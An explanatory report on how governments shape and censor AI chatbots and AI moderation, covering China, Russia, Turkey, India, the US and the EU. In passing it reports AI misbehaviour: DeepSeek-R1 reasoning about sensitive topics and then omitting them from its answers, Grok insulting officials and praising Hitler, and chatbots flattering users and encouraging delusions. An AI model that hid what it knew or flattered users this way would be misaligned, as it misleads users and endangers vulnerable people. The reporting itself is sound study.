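The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which companies have no direct legal duty to follow, but the filing procedure gives them a reason to. According to Bit Wise, a company applying to release a chatbot has to submit its data-labelling rules, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. The standard explains how to prepare all three, and its introduction lists filing and registration among the work it supports. A company could ignore the standard, but would then have to convince the regulator in some other way.

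Companies usually test their own models. They may hire an outside agency, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that almost none do. Self-testing alone would be a weak check, because the company writes the questions, can train the model on similar ones and marks the answers. Officials also get access to the model before release and run their own tests. NetEase reports that provincial offices often demand higher scores than the standard requires. It advises clients to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, though the draft and final versions of the standard both set a minimum of 2,000.

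Slashdot's *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule* quotes a December 2025 Wall Street Journal report that describes an "ideological test" chatbots have to pass before going public. The state names the kinds of risk and sets the pass marks, but it delegates enforcement to the companies, which each decide what words and questions belong under those risks. By collecting every company's list, officials can also see which companies are more cautious and ask the others to match them.

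The standard's tests score a model's replies to plain questions, so they do not show how it behaves in a long conversation. Passing them also does not show whether the company restricts the same answers that officials would. Researchers can learn more about this by asking the finished services sensitive questions.

### What five chatbots blocked

Ablove and colleagues, whose study appeared at the NDSS computer security conference in 2026, tested five popular chatbots in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger it and put them to the chatbots in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each question five times, starting a new chat each time and leaving web search on.

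The team recorded what appeared on the screen and the signals the service sent to the browser. This let them separate blocking by software outside the model from refusals the model had learned in training. They counted only the blocking. The table shows the share of the 80 questions that each service blocked at least once.

| Service and company | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
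|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 74% | 76% | 83% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 35% | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 4% | 6% | 8% |

All five companies work under the same national rules, yet Baidu-Chat blocked about thirteen times as many of the questions as Doubao did. Each company draws up its own lists, so some may be more cautious than others. Doubao's model may also have learned to refuse or to give the official account, leaving less for a filter to block. Ablove and colleagues did not count the models' own refusals, so a low figure does not mean that a chatbot answered freely.

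Every service blocked some questions as soon as the user sent them. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both simplified and traditional Chinese. They also blocked a question about "May 35th", a coded way of writing 4 June, the date of the massacre.

Three of these services blocked the same questions at this point in both Chinese scripts, but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of three questions about disputed sovereignty in English, but more often than not answered the same questions in full in Chinese. Perhaps its Chinese replies were closer to the official position, though the study does not test this.

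Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked questions around the web search step. Kimi did this most, with nearly a third of its blocks coming after the search finished and before the answer began. DeepSeek seldom searched the web for these questions, but it blocked more than three-quarters of the conversations in which it did, compared with about 12% of the others. The search results may have contained material that set off the filter, or DeepSeek may have searched mainly for the more sensitive questions.

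All five services could also stop an answer while the model was writing it or afterward. The researchers found 349 cases in which a service blocked its answer to a question at least once in five attempts, but it blocked all five answers in only 29 of them. The model words its answer differently each time, even when the question is the same, so it may or may not use a phrase that the filter catches.

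The filters also blocked harmless facts. DeepSeek's filter blocked most answers to "Who is the leader of China?", apparently because they contained the name Xi Jinping. Qwen's model once named Xi correctly and described his offices, but the service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content. Deleting everything that mentions the leader may be safer for a company than judging each mention, but it is hard to reconcile with the standard's requirement that models answer questions about China's political system. The final standard was not yet in force when the team ran its tests.

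Blocking looked different on each service. Qwen sometimes displayed part of an answer and then removed it. Baidu-Chat cut some answers off after a word or two, or suggested changing the subject. Doubao stopped partway and added "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looked like an ordinary reply. When DeepSeek blocked a question at the start, its message looked the same as a refusal by the model, and the researchers needed the hidden signals to tell them apart.

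Some of this censorship is more obvious than it should be according to the theory of friction. A user who watches an answer disappear learns that the subject is forbidden and that the system had produced an answer. In DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average almost as long as complete ones, so the models had usually written most of a reply before the filter acted. Companies may accept this because blocking a forbidden answer late is better for them than leaving it on the screen.

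The percentages do not measure how often ordinary users have a question blocked, because the team chose questions likely to be blocked. Companies have also changed their services since March 2025. The researchers connected from outside mainland China, and the services could behave differently inside it. Smaller tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan found the same consistent blocking, so these companies were applying China's limits to people abroad as well.

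### What DeepSeek reasoned and what it answered

Censorship is easy to see when a filter replaces an answer, but harder to see when a model has learned to avoid a subject, because the model may write about something else instead. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for this kind of avoidance in DeepSeek-R1. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the researchers could compare the reasoning with the answer.

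The researchers took 646 topics from the archive of China Digital Times, a site that preserves articles censored in China. Each topic had at least one censored article. In February and March 2025, they asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each topic as a social issue in China. They also gave it 20 other topics that Chinese censors were unlikely to mind, such as the 2023 fires on Maui.

The model's service refused outright on only 12 of the 646 topics, with an error message or an empty reply. For another 72 topics, about 11%, the reasoning used keywords from the question but the answer contained none of them. None of the 20 comparison topics produced either result. The problem was most common for topics on legal institutions, politics and history, and more common for specific events than for general issues. It did not occur for technology or the environment. Qiu and colleagues read the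 affected cases and found that most involved criticism of the government or its leaders, with explicit calls for collective action.

Counting keywords is a rough way to find censorship, because an answer can discuss a protest without repeating the question's words, or repeat them all and leave out the deaths. The model's reasoning is a useful check, since it shows that the topic came up before the model wrote something else. The comparison topics are a weaker check because there were few of them, and the researchers left China out of both the request and most of the topics.

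Qiu and colleagues also tried to measure smaller omissions. They gave R1's reasoning to a second DeepSeek model, treated its reply as the answer R1 should have written, and compared the words in that reply with those in R1's actual answer. The actual answers used words such as "transparency", "oversight" and "law" less often. On general topics, they used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, which are common words in the party newspaper *People's Daily*.

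This part of the evidence is weaker because the second model has its own training and habits of phrasing, and may have its own restrictions, so its answers don't necessarily show what R1 would say if its restrictions were removed. The words missing most often from R1's answers included "review", "dimension" and "suggestion". A model might well use such words if it took the reasoning for a draft to assess. "Innovation" and "enhance" are also ordinary words in Chinese business writing.

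DeepSeek's public chatbot blocked 38% of the simplified Chinese questions in the other study, while Qiu and colleagues found outright refusals on only 2% of topics. The questions and models differed, and Qiu and colleagues used DeepSeek's interface for software developers instead of the public chatbot. Results for one product can therefore be a poor guide to another from the same company. Larger comparisons of refusals across many models have the same problem.

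### Enforcement and the cost of control

Regulators can punish a company that skips the procedure. Ablove and colleagues name two websites that officials reportedly ordered to stop offering generative AI because the sites had not met the legal requirements. Developers can also face criminal charges. In January 2026 a court heard the appeal in what Merits & Tree calls China's first case of an AI service provider receiving a criminal sentence over pornographic content.

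The CAC also runs periodic internet clean-ups called "Clear and Bright", and in April 2025 it began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that in one three-month period, authorities removed nearly 1 million pieces of AI-generated content that they considered illegal or harmful. That total probably comes from this campaign. It shows that officials can act on a large scale, but it does not separate political material from fraud, fake celebrity videos or pornography, or show what companies' filters blocked before anyone saw it.

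Officials disagree on how far to go. Semafor, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that some hesitate to regulate too much because they fear China will fall to "second-tier status" behind the United States in AI. In public, the government tries to satisfy both sides. In July 2026 a spokesman for the planning agency compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, as TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reports. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to swiftly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Both men were speaking about AI in general, so this is only indirect evidence of a dispute over censorship.

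In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked regulators for a more open attitude to training data and suggested placing more of the restrictions on output. A developer that discards a large source because it contains forbidden pages also loses useful text, and Chinese developers already had trouble finding enough good data. Filtering answers instead lets the model keep more knowledge, but it annoys users who get an error when they ask who leads their country. Large companies can afford teams for this work more easily than start-ups can.

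So far the rules have not kept Chinese companies from building strong models. The planning agency's spokesman said in July that people around the world had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. These models might have been better without the rules, but nobody has measured the difference. Any remaining gap with foreign models is also hard to attribute to the rules, because American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China could slow developers down too.

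Alibaba's suggestion would also change how far Chinese control reaches. People who download an open-weight model get the gaps that the data rules left in its knowledge, but not the filters that run on the company's own service. If regulators relaxed the data rules to help companies compete, Chinese citizens might notice little change as long as the filters worked, while foreign users of the open versions could get a better-informed model.

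## Laws, orders and pressure on AI answers in other countries

China requires public chatbots to pass a political approval procedure. Other governments have mostly used narrower means, such as certificates for approved models, court orders against particular posts, conditions in purchasing contracts or threatening letters. Many countries also apply ordinary laws to chatbots, such as those against libel or child abuse material, which do not stop people from learning how they are governed.

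Five questions help distinguish ordinary regulation from control of what a population can know. Has the government published its demand? Can a court review it? Does it apply only to AI that the government buys, or to all AI? Does it name viewpoints that answers must favour or avoid? Can citizens still use a rival source? Critics can dispute a published demand and a court can strike it down, but they can do little about a demand made in an unrecorded phone call.

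### Russia's test of "traditional values"

Russia's lower house, the State Duma, passed a law on large AI models on 8 July 2026, one day after its first vote on it (Meduza, *Russia’s State Duma passes law regulating AI*, 2026). President Vladimir Putin signed it later that month (Interfax, *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies*, 2026). The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, by the lawyers Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), lists ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as foreign examples, and YandexGPT and the bank Sber's GigaChat as Russian ones.

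Developers can seek official status in Russia for a model as either "sovereign" or "national". A sovereign model has to be entirely Russian-made, while a national model may use foreign components available under an open licence. For either status, a Russian-owned company has to develop the model and keep its data in Russia, and the model has to comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

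A 2022 Russian presidential decree lists 17 traditional values, including patriotism, strong family and the unity of the peoples of Russia. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes a separate law that uses the list to restrict films and online content. Experts at the HSE Centre for Religion and Law warned in August 2025 that officials could apply that law arbitrarily, because nobody had spelled out what the values mean in practice. Testing AI answers against these values raises the same difficulty. Russian law lets some conscripts do civilian service instead of joining the army. A chatbot that explained how to apply would be giving accurate legal information, but an examiner might still mark it down for lack of patriotism.

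In November 2026 Russia's digital ministry published draft rules for testing whether AI models comply with traditional values, which the independent channel TV Rain describes in *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences would do the testing at public expense. Developers would disclose the model's architecture and size and give the institute unlimited access to its programming interface. The institute would compare the model's answers with reference answers, partly by using other AI models as judges. The ministry plans for the rules to take effect on 1 March 2027.

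In China, companies write most of the test questions themselves and keep them private. Under the Russian draft, the test tasks would be published and updated no more than once a year. If the final rules keep this provision, journalists and developers will be able to read what the state asks a model about the war in Ukraine or the Soviet past. Developers could then train a model to pass the published questions without changing its other answers much.

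Russia's values test for AI models is voluntary, according to a *Vedomosti* newspaper report relayed by BFM.ru in *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026). Developers whose models pass get access to state support and public contracts. But from 1 March 2027 the government may also name cases in which only sovereign or national models are allowed. The law's explanatory note mentions sensitive areas such as government information systems. Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the list could grow. If it included schools, pupils would get answers in class only from models that had passed the test. Systems already using another model by 1 March 2027 would have until September 2032 to switch, as long as they kept their data in Russia.

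Putin has defended the policy on grounds of both security and culture. At a conference in November 2026, he said that a model trained on foreign values "imperceptibly suggests" them to millions of people and shapes their minds, according to the newspaper Kommersant's report *Путин: нельзя допустить использования ИИ против России* (2026). He also warned that someone abroad could press a button and make everything stop working. Another Kommersant report, *Путин призвал обучать ИИ-модели на отечественных ценностях* (2026), says he called on scientific and cultural institutions to digitise more material for training Russian models and described this as a question of the sovereignty of "our thinking".

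The fear of being cut off has some basis. New rules at Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude, cut off up to 90% of accounts belonging to people in Russia, according to CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026). But a Russian model could keep working through any foreign boycott and still give a frank account of the war, so the risk of losing access doesn't mean that a replacement has to pass a test of patriotism.

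An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) interprets the proposal as an extension of Russian military doctrine, in which officers treat shaping people's worldview as a security task. *Sovereign Intelligence*, from the Ukraine Crisis Media Center, which campaigns against Russian propaganda, argues that the law turns AI into a propaganda weapon and claims that the government could reserve sensitive areas for sovereign models and exclude foreign technology completely. The government could do so, but the law also lets it admit national models with foreign components. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko defended the criteria as a way to give Russian AI "its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields.

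Russia may need those foreign components. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) argues that almost all major Russian models are based on foreign ones. A national model could therefore pass the test and still carry associations, or even political restrictions, from the country where its base model was trained.

The Russian law does not ban foreign chatbots. An earlier draft banned cross-border AI services, but lawmakers removed the ban after criticism, according to the law firm Denuo (2026). Companies may still break Russia's data rules by sending a customer's personal data to a foreign model. Russian users could not open ChatGPT's website for several hours in September 2026, according to BFM.ru's *Сайт нейросети ChatGPT перестал открываться в России* (2026). Connections broke before they reached OpenAI's servers, which could mean a block inside Russia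 or a network fault.

Putin has also suggested that phone buyers should be able to choose among several AI apps, including Russian ones, instead of getting a single preinstalled foreign app. In *Путин обвинил иностранный ИИ в навязывании россиянам «нетрадиционных» ценностей* (2026), the Belarusian opposition site Charter97 presents this as a hint that Russian models should come preinstalled. The change Putin described would add options, but it could reduce them in practice if the Russian apps came first on the screen while foreign companies kept closing accounts.

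Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, forbids using AI to make or spread fake content that could seriously endanger national security or public order. The law is harder to judge from its wording, because a democracy might pass a similar rule against a forged video of a general announcing an invasion. But Vietnam's criminal code also punishes making or distributing material against the state with up to 20 years in prison, and the ruling Communist Party supervises the courts, so a developer there has good reason to treat content that contradicts the official account as fake.

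### Turkey and India react to particular answers

Russia's rules are meant to shape answers in advance, whereas Turkey acted after a chatbot had already given them. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, replied to users with vulgar insults about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and the republic's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court restricted access to the content. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish professor of internet law, said the authorities had identified about 50 posts.

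Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey that can bring up to four years in prison, and officials presented the Grok case as ordinary enforcement. Others also objected to Grok that week because it had praised Hitler, and its developer, xAI, was deleting what it called inappropriate posts. Critics object mainly to the insult law, which prosecutors have used against journalists, students and opposition politicians. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated Vedat Şorli's freedom of expression by punishing him under this law, and it called on Turkey to change the law. Turkey was still applying it in 2025.

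A block on 50 posts leaves the rest of Grok's answers available, but it does not stop the model from writing new insults. Only its developer, xAI, can do that. If xAI trained Grok to avoid insulting Erdoğan, the model might also become less likely to discuss corruption allegations against him, since a rule against insults is difficult to apply to every possible phrasing. A court order about past posts can therefore put pressure on xAI to change future answers that no judge has examined.

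In February 2024, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described policies attributed to him as fascist, but avoided a similar question about Donald Trump. A minister accused Google of breaking Indian law. Google replied that Gemini was not always reliable, especially on current events, and that it had worked quickly to fix the problem.

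On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory to online platforms. It told them to make sure their AI did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections, and to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to the public. A general election was weeks away, and the government said it was concerned that unreliable systems could mislead voters. Developers and civil liberties groups objected that an advisory could not create a licensing system that parliament had never approved. The minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, replied that the advisory was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups, and that seeking permission would protect companies from consumer lawsuits.

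Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and let platforms release an unreliable model if they labelled it unreliable. India's later rules on AI-generated material, which took effect in February 2026, cover synthetic audio, images and video, and require labels and fast removal of unlawful material. Their definition of synthetic content does not include a chatbot's written opinion of the prime minister.

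The permission rule lasted only two weeks, but during that time any company planning a new chatbot for India had to consider whether it could lose access to the market over an awkward answer about Modi. It is hard to know how much this affected companies' choices. Google announced in March 2024 that it was restricting Gemini's answers about the Indian election, but it had said in December 2023 that it would do this for elections in general.

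### The American order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Under the order, LLMs that federal agencies buy must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty, and must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Trump justified the order by saying that ideology makes models inaccurate. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. It also declares that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

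The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply documents about the model and its acceptable uses, and give officials a way to report answers that break the two principles. Under the order, companies can show neutrality by disclosing material such as their hidden instructions and test results, and the budget office should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. A company that breaks the terms and does not fix the problem can lose its contract and be charged for shutting the system down.

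The difficulty is that the order defines DEI to include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Suppose a labour department official asks a chatbot whether employers discriminate by race. Researchers have repeatedly sent out job applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and often found that names common among Black Americans brought fewer replies. The order's truthfulness requirement favours reporting this, but a cautious vendor might leave it out or bury it in qualifications for fear that an official would call it ideology. Defenders of the order can answer that it forbids developers from intentionally building in partisan judgements and does not forbid models from reporting research. It also allows such judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them.

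Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, urged AI companies to resist the order, arguing that politicians should not use their power to change what chatbots say, even if the complaints of bias were accurate. The usual reply is that the government, like any customer, may decide what to buy. American law partly accepts this. In a 2013 case about funding to fight HIV, the Supreme Court held that the government may decide which activities it pays for, but may not use the money to make an organisation adopt the government's view as its own. A requirement for the chatbot that an agency uses is therefore much easier to defend than a requirement for everything the vendor sells.

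In practice, it may be hard to keep the government and public versions of a model separate. A company could give agencies a version with special instructions and leave its public chatbot unchanged. But it could also decide that training one model for everybody is cheaper, and then the government's preferences would affect people who never deal with a federal agency. The order neither requires nor prevents this.

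### Pressure without an order

Officials can also pressure a company without using formal power over its answers. Americans call this jawboning. It can work even if the official would lose in court, since a company may find it cheaper to change an answer than to pay for a lawsuit.

In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a report that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey called such answers deceptive, cited the state's consumer protection law and demanded internal records about how the companies design their chatbots. He included Microsoft even though its chatbot had reportedly declined to rank the presidents.

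Bailey argued that companies should not present propaganda as fact. Consumer law can apply to a company that lies about its product, for example by advertising a rigged chatbot as neutral. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and critics saw a state official threatening companies because their products had not been favourable enough to the president. A letter from more than 40 attorneys general in December 2025 was different. They asked 13 AI companies for safety tests and outside audits because chatbots had flattered users and encouraged their delusions, sometimes before a suicide. They did not ask the companies to favour any political opinion.

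The main legal limit on this kind of pressure comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2024. Maria Vullo regulated insurance companies in New York. According to the NRA, a gun rights group, she told the insurance market Lloyd's that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The court held that officials may criticise a viewpoint and try to persuade others to reject it, but may not coerce a private company in order to punish or suppress that viewpoint. It concluded that Vullo's alleged conduct, if true, was unlawful coercion of this kind.

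Lower courts look at an official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, any mention of consequences, and whether the recipient took the message as a threat. Bailey had the power to investigate and named a law the companies might have broken, so a company that sued would have had a serious argument, but it would also have had to be willing to fight an attorney general. Even the NRA gained little for itself, because an appeals court ruled in 2025 that Vullo was immune from its claim for damages.

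Users are in a weaker position than companies to challenge government pressure in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to remove their posts could not sue, because they had not shown that specific officials caused specific removals or would probably do so again. Chatbot users would find it even harder to prove their case, since they would have to know that an answer had changed and connect the change to an official's private letter or call.

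### The European Union's duty to protect civic discourse

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes". Each company chooses its own measures, but the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover if those measures are inadequate.

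The duty also covers AI answers inside such a service. In May 2024, before the European elections, the Commission demanded documents from Microsoft about the AI features of its search engine, Bing, because it feared that invented answers and deepfakes could mislead voters. The law is harder to apply to separate chatbots because it was written for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the threshold.

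The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that AI answers about voting draw on reliable sources, such as the electoral authorities. This is good advice for questions about when the polls close, but less helpful for questions about whether those authorities counted the votes honestly. A government that had taken control of its electoral commission would benefit from a chatbot that always deferred to that commission.

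In a 2025 report, Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the act a foreign censorship threat. They argue that vaguely defined risks and large fines push companies to remove lawful opinions. This mechanism is real, and Chinese regulators also rely on it. The Commission replies that the act favours no viewpoint, that companies must consider freedom of expression when they reduce risks, and that they can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Platforms must give users reasons for removing their posts, and users can appeal.

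These protections fit chatbots badly because they apply when a platform restricts something a user has posted. Someone who asks a chatbot about a party leader and is refused an answer hasn't posted anything. If a company blocked every question about an election to avoid a fine, it would not have to give its users such an explanation. The act requires the largest services to publish reports on their risks and countermeasures, but these reports are too general to show what happened to a particular answer.

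### Where regulation becomes control

The table answers the five questions for these measures. It leaves out Vietnam, where the answers depend more on the courts and police than on the AI law.

| Measure | Public? | Can a court review it? | Whose AI does it affect? | Does it name viewpoints? | Are rival sources available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's 2026 law | Yes, but the test rules are still a draft | On paper, though judges rarely resist the Kremlin | Models seeking official status, and later any use the government lists | Yes, through 17 official values | Foreign chatbots are legal but harder to use |
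| Turkey's 2025 Grok order | Yes | Yes, but the insult law has outlasted a defeat in Strasbourg | Everyone's in Turkey | It protects the president, Atatürk and religion | Yes |
| India's first 2024 advisory | Yes | Yes, though its legal force was unclear | Everyone's in India | No, but it followed an answer about Modi | Yes |
| US order of 2025 | Yes | Yes | The federal government's | Yes, DEI | Yes |
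| Missouri's 2025 letters | Yes | Yes, if a company sues | Potentially everyone's | In effect, by objecting to a low ranking of Trump | Yes |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yes | Yes | The largest services' | No, but "civic discourse" is vague | Yes |

All six demands are public, partly because the table could not include secret ones. Publication is therefore weak evidence of freedom, and China publishes its standard too. The American order names a viewpoint but covers only what the government buys, while the European act reaches hundreds of millions of people without naming one. A measure that named a viewpoint and reached that many people would be more worrying than either of these.

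*Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments and companies could misuse the methods that make AI models safe, proposes a different test. It counts a restriction as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest it. The second condition describes what is wrong with a secret instruction to a developer. The first is harder to apply, because human rights treaties let states restrict speech when this is necessary to protect national security, public order or other people's reputations. Russia and Turkey both give such reasons, and someone independent has to decide whether those reasons are good.

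Rival sources matter most when that independent judge is missing. If an American agency's chatbot left out the research on job applications, an official could find it with another chatbot in a minute. A Russian pupil could do the same at home today if a foreign service still accepted the pupil's account. Ball and Hackemann recommend competition among many models for a similar reason, but competition protects people less if every company fears the same regulator.

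The same law can also become more restrictive without a change to its text. From March 2027 the Russian government can by decree add to the list of uses reserved for approved models. A list limited to tax offices and ministries would be much like a purchasing rule, but one that included schools, libraries and news sites would determine what many Russians could learn from AI, even if foreign chatbots remained legal. An American president would need new legal authority to extend the 2025 order from federal offices to the public, and would then have to defend the rule under the First Amendment.

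## Leaked files and investigations on AI that sorts and floods human speech

Rules for chatbots affect only what people learn from chatbots, but most political talk still takes place between people, in posts, group chats and comment threads. Governments rarely disclose how they use AI to sort, demote or drown out this talk, so outsiders rely mostly on leaked files, job advertisements, procurement records and AI companies' reports on users they have banned.

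Most of the evidence is about intentions and purchases. Sales brochures show what companies hope to sell and contracts show what agencies bought, but neither proves that officials used a system or that it changed anyone's mind. There are some signs of deployment, but very little evidence about effects.

### How a language model finds what a keyword list misses

Older filters compare each post with a list of banned words, and Chinese users learned to get around them. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* gives the example of "river crab", which sounds like the Chinese word for "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. The filter missed the phrase, so a human moderator had to catch it. Users also posted criticism as upside-down pictures of text, which older image-reading software couldn't read.

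Suppose someone writes, "The river crabs came last night and now my page is lovely and clean." The platform's software gives the post to a language model with descriptions of the categories to look for. If the post is a picture or a voice message, the software extracts the words first. Because the model was trained on many passages in which "river crab" appears near complaints about deleted posts, it can connect the crabs with the clean page and label the post a complaint about censorship, even if nobody has added "river crab" to a list. A new joke is harder to recognize, but the words around it may still reveal its meaning.

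The platform then uses the label to decide what to do with the post. *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), says the search company Baidu sells a moderation system that uses probability thresholds to block posts, limit their spread or queue them for review. For example, a platform could delete a post if the model gives a 95% probability that it is forbidden, and send it to a human reviewer if the probability is only 60%. Reviewers' decisions are used to retrain the model, so it may catch a joke within days of first missing it.

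Even an accurate model makes many mistakes when forbidden posts are rare. Suppose 1,000 of 10 million posts contain veiled criticism, and the model flags 90% of them and 1% of the rest. It will flag 900 critical posts and almost 100,000 harmless ones. The company can delete all the flagged posts and annoy its users, or pay people to check them.

### Why companies still hire censors

The Insider reports that AI has removed the need for large numbers of manual moderators in China, leaving people to train the systems and decide the hardest political cases. Ryan and colleagues agree that AI now does much of the work. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers, many of which asked for "political acumen" or sensitivity to news, and they cite Open Technology Fund research that found more than 3,000 companies recruiting and supplying censorship staff in 2025. These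 findings show that firms are still hiring reviewers, but not how many they have let go.

| | Human review | Automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Junior reviewers most often earn 3,000–6,000 yuan (about $420–840) a month | Probably much less per post, but companies also pay for computing and human checks |
| Speed | As fast as a person can read or watch | Seconds, according to Ryan and colleagues |
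| Errors | Better with satire, coded language and shifting political limits | Keyword filters were crude, as the 2013 experiment showed; newer models read context better, but their error rates are mostly secret |
| Staff | Two or three censors per 50,000 users, by the 2013 recommendation | Fewer, though people still judge unclear cases and correct the model |

At the 2013 ratio, a site with 10 million users would need 400 to 600 censors. At the pay in the 2025 advertisements, their wages would total 1.2 to 3.6 million yuan a month. If software could handle nine cases in ten, the site might need only 40 to 60 censors. The saving may matter most to small companies. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their moderation tools to other firms, so a small forum can now buy a level of censorship that once required a large staff.

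The software is weaker in languages with less text to learn from. Ryan and colleagues found that DeepSeek and other commercial Chinese models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly, and that companies have little financial reason to improve them. The state is paying for the work instead. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its website describes a planned "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and sentiment and give early warnings. The website doesn't show that the platform is working, and employers were still advertising in 2025 for reviewers who could read Tibetan and Uyghur.

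### The sorting instructions on an open server

Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found a large set of Chinese news articles and AI instructions on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) reports that the set contained 133,000 items and took up 300 gigabytes. Some analysts took the files as a sign that AI is replacing human censors.

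The instructions describe a more limited task. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025), which examined a small part of the data, found the same prompt attached to each article. It tells a language model to act as a data annotator "for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. Military information, "social developments" and "current affairs developments" have the highest priority. Other categories include culture and sports. When China Media Project gave the prompt and an article to Baidu's chatbot, the chatbot returned a category in a format that other software could read.

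The articles were from 2024. One advised families whose relatives the Shanghai police had detained without charge, and another described a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses. The system appeared to sort them by subject, regardless of accuracy. The stated purpose was to filter information for "public opinion monitoring services", so the results may have gone to an analyst writing a report for officials rather than to software that deletes posts.

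China Media Project writes that the data strongly suggest Baidu is automating work once done by human reviewers, but it could not confirm that Baidu made the dataset. A safer conclusion is that someone built or tested a system that uses a language model to sort sensitive news. The files do not show whether a regulator ordered the categories, whether anyone used the results, or whether any posts were removed because of them.

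There is better evidence that officials buy this kind of monitoring. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) found from procurement records and company websites that Chinese courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices now routinely buy monitoring services. The industry grew after a 2007 scandal. Parents searching for missing children exposed a brick kiln complex in Shanxi province that held more than 400 people in slave-like conditions, and anger spread online faster than censors could contain it. In 2016 the central government made offices at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents.

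A hospital that receives an early warning about long waiting times could hire more doctors, or it could try to hide the complaints from its superiors. Bad publicity can damage officials' careers, which gives them a reason to do either. Monitoring by local offices therefore does not guarantee that the central government learns more about local failures.

### How a feed can promote the official line

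A social media feed ranks posts by a score, usually based on a model's estimate of how likely the user is to watch, like or share each one. Since March 2022, China has required services with personalised recommendations to ensure their algorithms "adhere to mainstream values" and "actively spread positive energy". Ryan and colleagues explain that "mainstream values" means the core socialist values, and that companies typically spread "positive energy" by promoting praise for party policies and national achievements.

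A platform could comply by adjusting the scores. Suppose that, for a particular user, a video about unpaid wages scores 0.30 and one about a new railway scores 0.20, so the wages video would normally appear first. If the platform halves the scores of sensitive videos and raises those of approved ones by a fifth, the wages video falls to 0.15 and the railway video rises to 0.24. Fewer people then see the wages video, so it gets fewer likes, which can lower its score further. The worker who posted it can still find it and may conclude that people just weren't interested.

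Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, filters videos before recommending them and blocks or demotes politically sensitive ones. In 2023 its owner, ByteDance, published a simplified explanation of the ranking system. The same year, WeChat's video service changed its recommendations to promote "positive" content and block "vulgar or unhealthy" material, according to a bulletin from the internet regulator.

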